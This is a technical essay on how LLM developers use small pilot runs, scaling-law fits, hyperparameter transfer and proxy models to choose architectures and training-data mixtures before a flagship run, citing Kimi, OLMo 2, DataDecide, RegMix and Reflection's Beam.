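The Kimi Linear project was itself technical validation for a future flagship such as K3, according to *Inside Kimi Linear*, a blogger's summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes. The summary also reports that the team started near 1 billion active parameters and required better benchmark results at each size before moving to the next. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 58 times as many as Kimi Linear (Kimi, 2026). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 uses KDA in three of every four attention layers, the ratio the team had picked using models with 653 million active parameters. Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 also follows Kimi Linear in omitting explicit position encodings. Proving that KDA helped at K3's size would require training a second K3 with standard attention.

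These projects disclose sizes and baselines much more readily than they disclose the score a change needed to move up.

| Project | Sizes in the tests | Baseline | Rule for moving up | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 1B parameters on 45B tokens; 3B on 100B | Llama-style model | Better target capabilities, or another benefit with acceptable harm | How much harm is acceptable |
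| Kimi K2 | 3B-parameter proxy (0.5B active) for some ablations | DeepSeek-V3 architecture | Scaling-law analysis guided the architecture | Hugging Face mentions only "some ablations" on the proxy |
| Kimi Linear | Two-layer toys; 0.65B to 1.7B active; 3B active on 1.4T tokens | Standard attention and a rival hybrid | Better benchmarks at each size, by a second-hand account | The margin required |
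| OLMo 2 ladder | 190M to 1.3B | Same recipe as the target models | None, since the aim was to forecast scores | Whether another recipe would do better |
| 801-30B | Full size on 604B, 1T and 3T tokens | The preceding pilot | Fix the faults found, then continue | Any pass mark, and the exact GPU-hours |

### The 801-30B pilots

The 801-30B team ran two pilots at full model size, stopping the first at 1 trillion tokens and the second at 3 trillion. Together, the pilots used about a third as many tokens as the 11.8-trillion-token main run. AI agents (language models that can search files and run code) did much of the investigation. The team gave the agents a shared record of training metrics, code changes, settings and test results.

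The hardest problem was balancing the load across the model's parallel subnetworks, called experts. A router decides which experts receive each token, and a penalty during training discourages it from overloading a few of them. The agents monitored MaxVio, which measures how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average. In the first pilot, the penalty was so strong that loads were nearly equal everywhere, which can prevent experts from specializing. In the second, the overall MaxVio looked normal, but layers 15 and 18 of the model's 48 were badly unbalanced.

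The agents searched the team's past code versions and settings and found that the cause was a change in how the code calculated the penalty, which interacted with the information the optimizer stores about certain parameters. The team cut the penalty's strength by a factor of 100, lowered the learning rate from 0.0027 to 0.0005, and moved the router's parameters from Muon to AdamW, an older optimizer. For the main run, the team also calculated the penalty over the whole batch and stopped shrinking certain parameters at each step.

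This worked only in part. After 3 trillion tokens, MaxVio in layer 15 was above 14 in the second pilot and around 5 in the main run. In the main run it rose sharply between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens and stayed high. Most of that rise came after the token count at which the longer pilot had stopped, and a pilot can only show faults that develop within its length.

The agents also looked for faults in the data by studying what the pilot models wrote. One model, given only the word "deepseek", wrote something resembling a secret access key and then repeated a configuration file. Another answered a request for dinner ideas with a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. The agents wrote programs to search all the training data for matching text and found the processing steps responsible, such as poor cleaning of configuration files. People decided which problems to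 investigate first and approved every fix. In about a month, the team resolved five faults that each involved more than one team. It believes such work could otherwise take months, though it had no comparison group.

For one question, the team ran a proper comparison, training four versions of the full-size model on 604 billion tokens each with different optimizers and ways of calculating the balancing penalty. Using AdamW everywhere gave an average benchmark score of 45.60. Using Muon for the experts raised it to 47.89, and using Muon for the attention layers as well raised it to 48.28. Calculating the penalty over smaller portions of the batch raised it slightly further, to 48.52, but the team rejected that option because its internal metrics were less stable. The 0.24-point gap is also weak evidence because it comes from single runs.

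At the same 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.78 in the first pilot, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The main run's score was slightly higher than the 56.48 that the second pilot reached with three times as many tokens, so on this measure the revisions helped at least as much as tripling the training length. But the team changed the data, optimizer settings and learning rate together, so it can't attribute the gains to any single change, or even to the pilots as a whole. The main run also included new question-and-answer data, which may have raised its scores on question-based benchmarks.

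The benchmark average is also an imperfect measure of post-training headroom, which is what the team wanted to know. The team gave 23 checkpoints from the main run a small amount of supervised fine-tuning and compared their rankings before and after. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.80 for 13 earlier checkpoints and only 0.44 for 10 later ones. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the base model's scores stayed near 61, which looked like stagnation, but scores after fine-tuning rose from 65.34 to 66.83. At least some of the flattening in benchmark gains therefore disappeared after fine-tuning, which complicates the team's suggestion that the unbalanced layer may be linked to it.

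These results help explain why *No Second Run* treats pilots as a way to find faults. Forecasting a score requires holding the recipe fixed while varying the scale, as in the OLMo 2 ladder, but the 801-30B team was rewriting its recipe between runs. The forecast would also have been of a base-model score, which ranked some checkpoints wrongly. Faults such as a leaked access key or an expert with fifteen times the average load are problems in any run, so a team can recognize them without a second run for comparison. Small losses of quality with no visible symptom are much harder to catch this way.

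## When results from small models hold for large ones

A pilot can expose a fault, but it can't show which of two sound recipes would produce the better model at full size. A developer can estimate this without paying for two flagship runs by training several small models with each recipe and extrapolating. This method has worked well for some questions and poorly for others.

### The formula and how researchers fit it

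Most researchers use a formula that DeepMind published in 2022, in its study of a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on text held out of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets, because nobody can predict every next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little training text. A and B scale these terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.3, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by about 19%.

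The developer has to estimate E, A, B, α and β from small runs. For the OLMo 2 forecasts, *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* used 16 runs, training each of its four model sizes on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The team averaged the loss over the last five checkpoints of each run. A program then adjusted the five constants until the formula's predictions came as close as possible to the 16 measured losses. It compared logarithms, so that a 1% miss counted equally at high and low losses, and used an error measure that limits the influence of one unusually bad run. To make a forecast, the team put the large model's N and D into the fitted formula.

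Training compute C is roughly 6ND FLOP, because each token takes about two calculations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If a developer keeps tokens and parameters in a fixed ratio, both grow with the square root of C. When α and β are also equal, the formula simplifies to L = E + kC^−γ, where k is a constant and γ is half of α. The reducible loss, L − E, then falls along a straight line when plotted against C on logarithmic axes.

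Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the company compares recipes this way. The team fits a curve to its current recipe at several sizes, then calculates how much compute that recipe would need to match the loss of a model with the proposed change. The efficiency gain is that figure divided by the compute the changed model used, so a value above one favors the change. One alternative layout for the model's experts had a gain of 1.03 when the team counted calculations but 0.82 when it counted training time, so the team kept its existing layout.

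In the most famous forecast of this kind, now more than three years old, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute (Liu, *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*). OpenAI used the same recipe at each scale, as in the OLMo 2 ladder.

### Carrying hyperparameters from narrow models to wide ones

These curves are only meaningful if the developer has tuned the models at every size, because the best settings change with size. In the OLMo 2 ladder, the learning rate fell from 0.00097 for the 190-million-parameter model to 0.00052 for the 1.3-billion-parameter one. A team that used one rate at every size would make some of its models perform worse than they could, which would distort the curve.

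Maximal update parametrization, or muP, gives rules for adjusting the settings as a network gets wider. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by its own parameter. Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. These moves tend to push the neuron's output in the same direction, so the output shifts by about n times the learning rate. In a network eight times as wide, the same learning rate causes a shift eight times as large, which may make training unstable.

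For these internal layers, muP therefore divides the learning rate by the width. It also adjusts the parameters' random starting values and the scale of the final output. A developer can search for the best learning rate with dozens of small runs at a width of 1,024. If the best rate is 0.0008, the developer would use 0.0001 for these layers at a width of 8,192.

Yang and colleagues published the rules for width in 2021 and similar ones for depth in 2024. The rules depend on the optimizer, so a team that switches to Muon has to work them out again. They also do not cover changes in the data or the length of training, and the large run usually differs from the small ones at least in length.

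### A worked rank reversal

Suppose two recipes have the same irreducible loss. Recipe A has a reducible loss of 1.00 × C^−0.10 and recipe B has 1.03 × C^−0.11, where C is compute in multiples of the small test. B is worse at the small test but improves slightly faster as compute grows.

| Compute (C) | Reducible loss of A | Reducible loss of B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.030 | 3.0% worse |
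| 10 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.7% worse |
| 19 | 0.745 | 0.745 | equal |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.621 | 1.6% better |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.482 | 3.9% better |

A developer that tests only at C = 1 will pick A, which could match B's loss at that size with 26% less compute. At C = 1,000, A would need 48% more compute to match B, adding about $240 million to the cost of a $500 million run. The developer would never see this extra cost, because it would never train B at full size.

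It could detect the reversal by testing both recipes at C = 1, 2, 4 and 8, using 3% of the flagship's compute in total. A would win all four, but its lead would shrink from 3.0% to 2.3%, 1.6% and 0.9%. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) proposes fitting a power law to the ratio of the two errors instead of a separate curve to each recipe. Here the ratio of B's loss to A's is 1.03 × C^−0.01, which drops below one near C = 19, where B overtakes A.

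That exponent of −0.01 is hard to measure. If random variation typically moved each of the four ratios by 2%, the standard error on the exponent would be about 0.013, larger than the exponent itself. Small errors in the exponent also move the crossing point a long way. The curves would cross near C = 4 with an exponent of −0.02 and near C = 370 with −0.005.

New methods commonly seem to lose some of their advantage as models get larger. Microsoft AI has found that the apparent benefits of new architectures and datasets often diminish as compute increases, so it tests changes at several sizes before adopting them. The Kimi Linear sweep showed the same pattern, although its extrapolated curves crossed far beyond the sizes tested.

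### How accurate the forecasts have been

In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) tested whether small training runs can predict the loss of much larger ones. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They fitted a loss formula to five small runs, which took about 100 GPU-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The formula predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, with 300 times as much compute, to within 0.7%. It was as accurate for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. The 100 hours do not include an earlier search through 435 configurations to find well-tuned small models.

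Benchmark scores were harder to predict. Gadre and colleagues added one larger run to the fit and predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within 0.05%. Without that run, the prediction was off by 10.64%, so the 0.05% was probably partly luck. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a story, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data.

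To predict benchmark scores, the OLMo 2 team first forecast the loss on the correct answers, then converted that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve, since accuracy starts at the level of guessing and flattens out near 100%. The 16 small models used less than 1% of the combined compute of the two target models. The results varied greatly between benchmarks, as these four of the eight show.

| Benchmark | 7B model, predicted | 7B model, actual | 13B model, predicted | 13B model, actual |
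|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |

Across all eight benchmarks, the forecast missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. But the errors were mostly in the same direction for both models, and the predicted gap between them was off by only 0.8 points on average. The forecast identified the better model on seven of the eight benchmarks, which was easy here because that model was bigger and had seen more text. Still, a developer choosing a recipe also needs only the gap, and a forecast that is wrong by the same amount for both recipes ranks them correctly.

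In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) gathered training records for 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to see how well the smaller models in each family predict the performance of the largest. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4%. Assuming that the large model would do no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18%.

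Choshen and colleagues considered a forecast error of 4% good enough, because they found no widely adopted change that had made less than a 4% difference to the loss. That seems too generous today, since the perplexity gap that helped decide the Kimi Linear architecture amounts to a difference in loss of only 1.2%. However, they acknowledged that their error figures may be too pessimistic for comparisons between recipes, since both forecasts may be biased in the same direction.

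They recommend training at least five models, which can be small, and using the loss from all but the very beginning of each run. They also found that training the target model for about 30% of its full length is often enough to predict its final loss. The longer 801-30B pilot covered about a quarter of the main run's length, so a slightly longer pilot could also have been used to predict the main run's final loss if the team had not changed the recipe afterward.

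### Fitting choices and noise

Researchers can get different forecasts from the same runs, depending on how they fit the data. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined data from the Chinchilla study and found a numerical problem in one of its three fitting methods. The original researchers acknowledged the problem. The corrected result agreed with the other two methods, so the study's main recommendation of about 20 training tokens per parameter still held.

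Another of the Chinchilla methods trains models of several sizes with equal compute, fits a parabola to their losses and takes the lowest point as the best size. A parabola is symmetric, but the true curve may rise faster on one side, which shifts the apparent minimum. *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* examines this error in simulations without noise, and compares the method's recommendations with those of other methods on Llama 3 training runs. Outsiders often can't check how a team fitted its curves. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, found that 23 of them, a little over half, did not describe their fitting method.

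A small error in one run's loss can cause a much larger error in the forecast. Suppose three runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, reach losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The short formula fits them exactly with E = 1 and forecasts a loss of 1.66 at a thousand times the largest run's compute. If the largest run had reached 2.30 instead, a difference of less than 1%, the fitted E would be 1.4 and the forecast 1.78, about 7.5% higher. Choshen and colleagues found that models trained from different random seeds can differ in loss by up to 3.5%. More runs would average out some of this noise.

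Benchmark scores add noise of their own. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying only the starting values in ten and only the data order in the other ten. They found that if a benchmark's scores varied a lot across these models, they also varied a lot across the last few checkpoints of a single run. A developer can therefore estimate the noise without extra training. On ARC-Challenge, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter run spanned 1.7 points.

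To measure how useful a benchmark is, Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between models by this noise. They then used models trained on 25 datasets to calculate decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small runs put in the same order as large ones. Across benchmarks, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither the spread nor the noise predicted it well alone. HellaSwag, for example, has little noise, but its scores lie so close together that it separates models poorly.

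Suppose one recipe is truly one point better than another, and each measured score has a standard deviation of one point. A single comparison will favor the wrong recipe 24% of the time, even if the ranking never changes with scale. Averaging four independent scores for each recipe would cut this to about 8%. Heineman and colleagues recommend averaging checkpoints, dropping noisy subtasks and replacing accuracy with smoother measures such as perplexity. But neighboring checkpoints share much of their training, so averaging four of them helps less than averaging four separate runs.

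### Four ways to draw the wrong conclusion

A precise measurement on a small model can still mislead. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat each change to a recipe like a treatment in a medical trial and list four ways a conclusion about it can fail:

- Statistical validity fails when there are too few runs to distinguish an effect from noise.
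- Internal validity fails when something other than the change caused the result. Newer models need less compute to reach a given benchmark score, but their developers have changed the training data as well as the architecture, so a comparison of published models can't give the architecture all the credit.
- External validity fails when an effect is real in the small model but does not carry over to the large one, as in the rank reversal above.
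- Construct validity fails when the experiment measures something other than what the researcher wanted to know. Privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on private text several times over to study what it would memorize in pretraining, where it might see that text only once. This tends to overestimate how much the model leaks.

Controlled experiments on small models have strong internal validity because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, and training enough models can provide statistical validity. Their main weakness is external validity. König and colleagues point out that only experiments at a larger scale can settle whether a result carries over, and that a small model reveals nothing about an ability that appears only in larger ones. The OLMo 2 team had this problem with standard multiple-choice questions, which models can't answer reliably until they have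 several billion parameters, so it checked which answer's text the model gave the highest probability instead.

### Ladders of small runs against a coupled recipe

The forecasting results don't necessarily contradict the 801-30B team's claim that a thorough proxy study costs as much as the flagship run. Gadre and colleagues and the OLMo 2 team varied only the size and length of training, while the 801-30B team was worried about changes that interact. König and colleagues likewise conclude that forecasts across scale have often succeeded, and that many failures came when researchers applied a result to a different recipe.

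Microsoft AI's ladder gives an idea of how much compute these tests take. It has eight model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters, and the team tests most architecture changes at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. If we approximate compute as tokens times active parameters, testing one change on the six smallest sizes at 100 tokens per active parameter would take about 0.6% of the compute of the 30-trillion-token main run. Adding the next size, 21.7 billion active parameters, would raise that to about 5%. Twenty changes would take 12% of the main run's compute on the shorter ladder and slightly more than the whole run on the longer one. The 801-30B team's claim is therefore too strong for a single question but about right for a long list of changes tested near full size. Even the longer ladder would cover only the combinations that the developer trains.

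Microsoft AI also found evidence for the 801-30B team's concern. Its conclusions about how best to balance load between experts could change depending on whether each expert had limited capacity. Load balancing was also the hardest problem in the 801-30B pilots. A team that tests one balancing method on a small model with slightly different software may get a precise answer that does not apply to its flagship.

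Small runs have been most reliable for forecasting the loss of one fixed recipe, at least up to a few hundred times their compute. Learning rates also transfer well across widths if the team follows rules such as muP's. Large differences between datasets often persist too. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project to build open models, found consistent dataset rankings across several training scales. However, König and colleagues cite a study in which small models stopped being a valid guide to data selection once other training settings changed.

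Architecture changes that help small models don't always help large ones. A developer can have some confidence in a change whose advantage holds steady over a wide range of model sizes, but much less in one tested at a single size, especially if it was the best of many candidates.

Small models are poor guides to scores on individual benchmarks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on such forecasts and found them unreliable. Small models are also poor guides to training stability. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the AI company Magic, reports that the company's first attempts to scale up a small model in late 2024 "kept blowing up". The gains from post-training may be the hardest of all to forecast, because a developer would have to post-train every model in the ladder and then hope that those gains also follow a smooth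 curve.

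## Choosing the training data mixture with small models

Data teams at the leading AI companies routinely train small models to decide what text goes into the full run, according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A team must choose which sources to use, what share of the training tokens each one supplies, how strictly to filter each source, and how many times to train on it.

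The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the outcome of one such decision. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were unique.

| Source | Share of training tokens | Average passes through the source |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 35.0% | 1.51 |
| Code | 35.5% | 2.32 |
| Science, technology and math | 23.9% | 2.11 |
| Web pages in other languages | 5.0% | 0.71 |
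| Other | 0.7% | 0.77 |

These choices constrain each other. A stricter filter leaves better text but less of it, so a run of the same length has to repeat that text more often.

In the standard procedure, a team chooses a size for the small proxy models and trains one on each candidate mixture, keeping everything else the same. It then scores the models, ranks the mixtures and runs a larger test on the top few. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that mixtures keep roughly the same ranking as the model grows.

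### DataDecide's 1,050 models

*DataDecide*, a study mostly by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, tested that assumption by training the larger model on every candidate. It used 25 data recipes made from public text collections. Some were whole collections, while others left out code, math or Reddit posts, applied stricter filters, or blended two collections in different proportions. The study trained models on each recipe at 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. Each model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter.

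To check the small experiments' predictions, the team averaged the largest models' accuracy for each recipe over three seeds and ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Let y_A and y_B be these averages for recipes A and B, and let ŷ_A and ŷ_B be the scores that a small experiment predicts. Decision accuracy is the share of recipe pairs for which ŷ_A − ŷ_B has the same sign as y_A − y_B. The 25 recipes make 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right on average.

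Ranking the recipes by the scores of 150-million-parameter models ordered about 80% of the recipe pairs correctly. Training one such model takes about 2% of the compute of a target-size model, so ranking all 25 recipes takes about half the compute of one target run.

The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes and extrapolating. For the same compute, none gave better decisions than the simple ranking, even though the better ones forecast scores to within about 6%. This is surprising, because only a fitted curve can anticipate a rank reversal. The fitted curves often crossed, but the team found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Changing the seed alone could move a large model's accuracy on a benchmark by about two points.

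Decision accuracy counts every pair of recipes equally, but a developer mainly needs to find the best recipe or one close to it. Suppose a small-scale ranking of 25 recipes is correct except that it puts the best one last. Only 24 of the 300 pairs are wrong, so decision accuracy is 92%, yet the developer will discard the best recipe. A ranking whose only error is reversing the order of the worst 12 recipes has a decision accuracy of just 78%, but the developer will still choose the best recipe. Regret measures how much worse the chosen recipe turns out to be than the best one available, which is closer to what the developer cares about.

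### What to measure on the small models

The choice of score also affects how well small models predict which data is better. Accuracy measures only whether the model gives the right answer the highest probability, which a small model may almost never do on a hard question. *DataDecide* also measured the average probability the model gave to the right answer. On two coding benchmarks, using this probability instead of accuracy raised decision accuracy from little better than guessing to about 80%. Once the proxy had more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy tended to be the better guide, so a team should change its measure as its test models grow.

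Neither measure worked on two math benchmarks. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty. Its 1-billion-parameter model gradually became less accurate on a set of math problems as it trained longer, while larger models steadily improved on the same data.

The rBridge method measures how much probability a small model gives to each token of a frontier model's written solution to a benchmark question. It weights tokens more heavily when the frontier model was confident about them, so that steps in the argument count for more than line breaks and turns of phrase. A small model that can't solve a problem may still give more probability to a correct solution after training on better data.

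Koh and colleagues used rBridge to rank *DataDecide*'s 25 recipes with proxy models of at most 98 million parameters. rBridge reached 80.8% decision accuracy and matched the accuracy of other measures with 100 to 733 times less compute. But this test used two benchmarks of school science and common sense, because scores on the math problems were too noisy even at the target size of 1.2 billion parameters.

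For math, they compared a 1-billion-parameter model with models of 13 and 32 billion parameters at 15 points in training on the same data. Averaged over six benchmarks, rBridge predicted the larger models' scores to within about 1.5 points. Any measure that improves steadily with training would do fairly well on this test, so the result is weaker evidence that rBridge can help choose between datasets. They also applied a formula fitted on one dataset to a second and predicted a 7-billion-parameter model's scores with low error, but one extra dataset is a small sample.

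### How the learning rate changes the ranking

*DataDecide* used the same learning rate for every data recipe at each model size. Wang and colleagues point out that a team preparing a flagship run tunes its settings to the data it has chosen. The best recipe for that run is therefore the one that performs best when every recipe is trained with its own best settings.

One experiment compared DCLM, a public collection of web text, with a version that had more of its repetitive text removed. A 125-million-parameter model did better with the original at one learning rate and with the cleaned version at a slightly higher one. Both rates are typical choices, so a team that tested only one of them would have no reason to doubt its answer.

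A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the optimizer takes a single step with learning rate η. The loss on held-out text changes by approximately

−ηa + ½η²c

The quantity a measures how well the direction that lowers the loss on the training text agrees with the direction that lowers it on the held-out text. The curvature c measures how sharply the held-out loss bends upward along the step. Both depend on the data. For example, one imaginary dataset might have a = 1.0 and c = 2,000, and another might have a = 0.9 and c = 1,000. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the held-out loss falls by 0.000090 with the first and 0.000085 with the second. At 0.0003, it falls by 0.000210 with the first and 0.000225 with the second, so which dataset lowers the loss more depends on the learning rate.

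At a very small learning rate, the curvature term almost vanishes and the ranking depends on a, which is roughly how closely the training text resembles the held-out text. Wang and colleagues argue that this resemblance also limits how well a large, carefully tuned model can do, and that ranking datasets by it gives much the same order at any model size. They prove a version of this for random-feature models, which are networks simple enough to analyze, but their evidence for real language models is experimental.

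Those experiments covered 23 data recipes and more than 20,000 training runs, with the large model tuned separately for each recipe. When the small models trained at standard learning rates, the correlation between their ranking of the recipes and the large model's was below 0.75. At learning rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model. Wang and colleagues recommend rates of about 0.00001 to 0.000001, ten to a hundred times lower than usual. A team that used standard rates and tried only its top few recipes on the large model could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe would have given.

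The rank correlation of 0.75 and *DataDecide*'s 80% are on different scales. If the underlying scores follow normal distributions, a rank correlation of 0.75 puts about 78% of pairs in the right order, and 0.92 puts about 88%. The two teams found similar accuracy at ordinary learning rates, though one called it a strong baseline and the other called it modest.

One risk of training at a very low learning rate is that it favors data that resembles the held-out text, so a team that validates on encyclopedia articles will tend to choose encyclopedia articles. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) warns that loss on generic text correlates poorly with later benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues found that low learning rates also improved the rankings on benchmarks, but only for models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on their data in a single pass.

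### Fitting a function over mixtures

A developer that has chosen its data sources but not their proportions can't test every possible mixture. Seventeen sources mixed in steps of 10% give about 5.3 million mixtures. Researchers therefore train a limited number of small models on different mixtures and use the results to estimate the best one.

DoReMi, an early method, trained one small model while raising or lowering the weight of each source according to its relative loss. The weights were then averaged over several rounds and used for the large model. RegMix instead trained many small models on random mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts performance from the proportions. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes RegMix's main experiment, which used 17 sources from the Pile, a public text collection, and 512 models with 1 million parameters, each trained on 1 billion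 tokens. Training all 512 takes about 2% of the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens. A third approach, data mixing laws, fits a formula for the loss at different proportions and extrapolates it to larger training budgets.

The latest methods build on these:

- Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RegMix-D*, fit the regression to the loss throughout each small run, so they can predict a different best mixture for each stage of training. With a 1-billion-parameter target, this beat RegMix and DoReMi across 13 tasks, even with only 128 small models.
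- *FastMix* (2026) uses gradient descent to search for the mixture and reports cutting the search from hundreds of GPU-hours to nearly one.
- *Olmix* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, deals with a practical problem, which is that teams keep adding, removing and revising sources. Over five such updates, reusing parts of the old mixture matched a full new search with 74% less compute. It scored 11.6% higher on benchmarks than training without any mixing method.

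Making the search cheaper saves little on a flagship run, since a few hundred GPU-hours cost less than $2,000 at 2024 prices. It matters more whether the mixture is still good at full size, and the evidence that very small models can predict this is weak. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) argues that automated methods have shown their value only on simple general abilities, and that tiny proxies tend to become inaccurate for math and code because they train too little. Reflection found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, a threshold 500 times the size of RegMix's proxies. But Reflection was looking for gains of a few percent, and RegMix may still be good enough to find rough proportions for broad sources.

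### Scarce sources and repeated reading

A small test can also mislead a developer about a source's value because the small model repeats the source's text fewer times than the large model will. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of excellent math text and plans to give it 10% of a 10-trillion-token run. The large model will train on that text ten times. A small model that trains on 10 billion tokens at the same proportions will see only 1% of the math text and never repeat any of it, so the test will probably overstate the source's value. The developer can correct this by giving the small model only 100 million tokens of the math text, so that it also makes ten passes. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) finds that matching the number of passes lets small mixture tests extrapolate where they otherwise fail, across several model sizes and datasets.

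Even when the number of passes over the data is matched, the best number may change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (October 2026), Wang and Kanamori trained models on a fixed collection of 100 million tokens derived from Wikipedia. This text made up 80% of each run and general web text made up the rest, so runs with more passes were also longer. The table gives the average loss on held-out Wikipedia-derived text, with the lowest loss for each model size in bold.

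| Passes | 35M parameters | 50M parameters | 80M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | not tested | 3.014 | 2.912 |
| 24 | 3.005 | 2.930 | **2.905** |
| 32 | not tested | **2.910** | not tested |
| 36 | 2.941 | not tested | 3.044 |
| 48 | **2.927** | 2.943 | not tested |

A 35-million-parameter model reached a loss 0.064 lower with 36 passes over the data than with 24, but an 80-million-parameter model reached a loss 0.139 lower with 24 passes than with 36. Losses varied by less than 0.01 between seeds, so this reversal isn't noise. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of formal math and code, a 520-million-parameter model did better with eight passes than with sixteen, by about 0.5. All 12 seeds agreed, and the eight-pass runs used half as many training tokens.

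This is probably because a larger model memorizes repeated text more readily, although Wang and Kanamori's diagnostic tests did not establish the cause. They model the loss as A + B/√r + PNr, where r is the number of passes and N is the model's size. The second term is the benefit of more training, and the third is the harm from repetition, which grows with the model's size. The loss is lowest when r equals (B/2PN)^(2/3), so doubling the model's size cuts the best number of passes by 37%. The formula worked well at 200 million parameters on two other collections, PubMed and Caselaw, but on Proof-Pile-2 it predicted that four passes would be best for the 520-million-parameter model, when the best number was eight.

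Predicting a short list of pass counts was safer than predicting a single best one. For each number of passes, Wang and Kanamori measured the gap between its loss and the lowest loss at each small model size. They fitted a line to that gap against the logarithm of model size, extended it to the target size, and kept the three counts with the smallest predicted gaps. On PubMed and Caselaw, these three included the best of the original seven at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. They estimate that this would take about 66% less compute than testing all seven at 520 million, even counting the small runs.

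Their setup was extreme, since most flagship sources are large enough not to need dozens of passes. Beam, for example, averaged only 2.3 passes through its code data. They also used the same learning rate at every size, so some of the shift may come from that rate suiting some sizes better than others.

### How Reflection tested data for Beam

Reflection tested every change to its pretraining data on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It converted each change in loss into an efficiency gain, the same measure Microsoft AI uses, and treated gains under 5% as possible noise. It shrank the data sources for each model size so that the small models repeated them about as often as Beam would.

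In these tests, larger models did best with less filtering. Reflection sorted its English web pages into 20 quality tiers of equal size and tested how many of the top tiers to keep. The smallest models did best on the top three and the largest on the top six. Beam's full run was much longer than any of these tests, so the team kept the top nine, which is 45% of the text. It then tested ways of repeating the better tiers more often, and the best one was about 10% more efficient than sampling the tiers equally. The choice of nine tiers extrapolates the trend from the smaller tests, and nobody has checked it at full size.

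Reflection used a different test for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which it trained Beam on another 950 billion tokens, mostly about code and technical subjects. The midtraining mixture had many small sources. To test one, the team trained a small model on a blend in which half the tokens came from the new source and half from the stable mixture from the previous large run. Because the stable half was the same in every test, the team could compare sources and see whether a new one damaged existing abilities. The team also traced sudden jumps in the loss to particular batches to find corrupted or badly formatted text.

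Testing a source at half of the mixture makes a weak effect easier to see, because a source that will supply 5% of the final mixture gets ten times that weight. But a source that helps at 5% may do harm at 50% by crowding out everything else, and the data in a small source may repeat far too often. The half-and-half test is therefore good for rejecting bad data but poorly suited to setting proportions. Reflection does not give the model sizes or the scores a source needed to pass.

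### A working procedure

A developer could combine these results as follows:

1. Include the current mixture among the candidates, and use models with at least 500 million active parameters if the expected differences are small.
2. Work out how many times the full run will read each source, and shrink the sources in the small runs to match.
3. Train one model per mixture at the usual learning rate and another at a rate 10 to 100 times lower. Repeat a few mixtures with new seeds to measure the noise.
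4. Score the models on the probability they give to correct answers, and on worked solutions for reasoning. Use held-out text that covers what the finished model should be able to do.
5. Keep about three mixtures, train them at two or more larger sizes, and tune the learning rate for each one separately.
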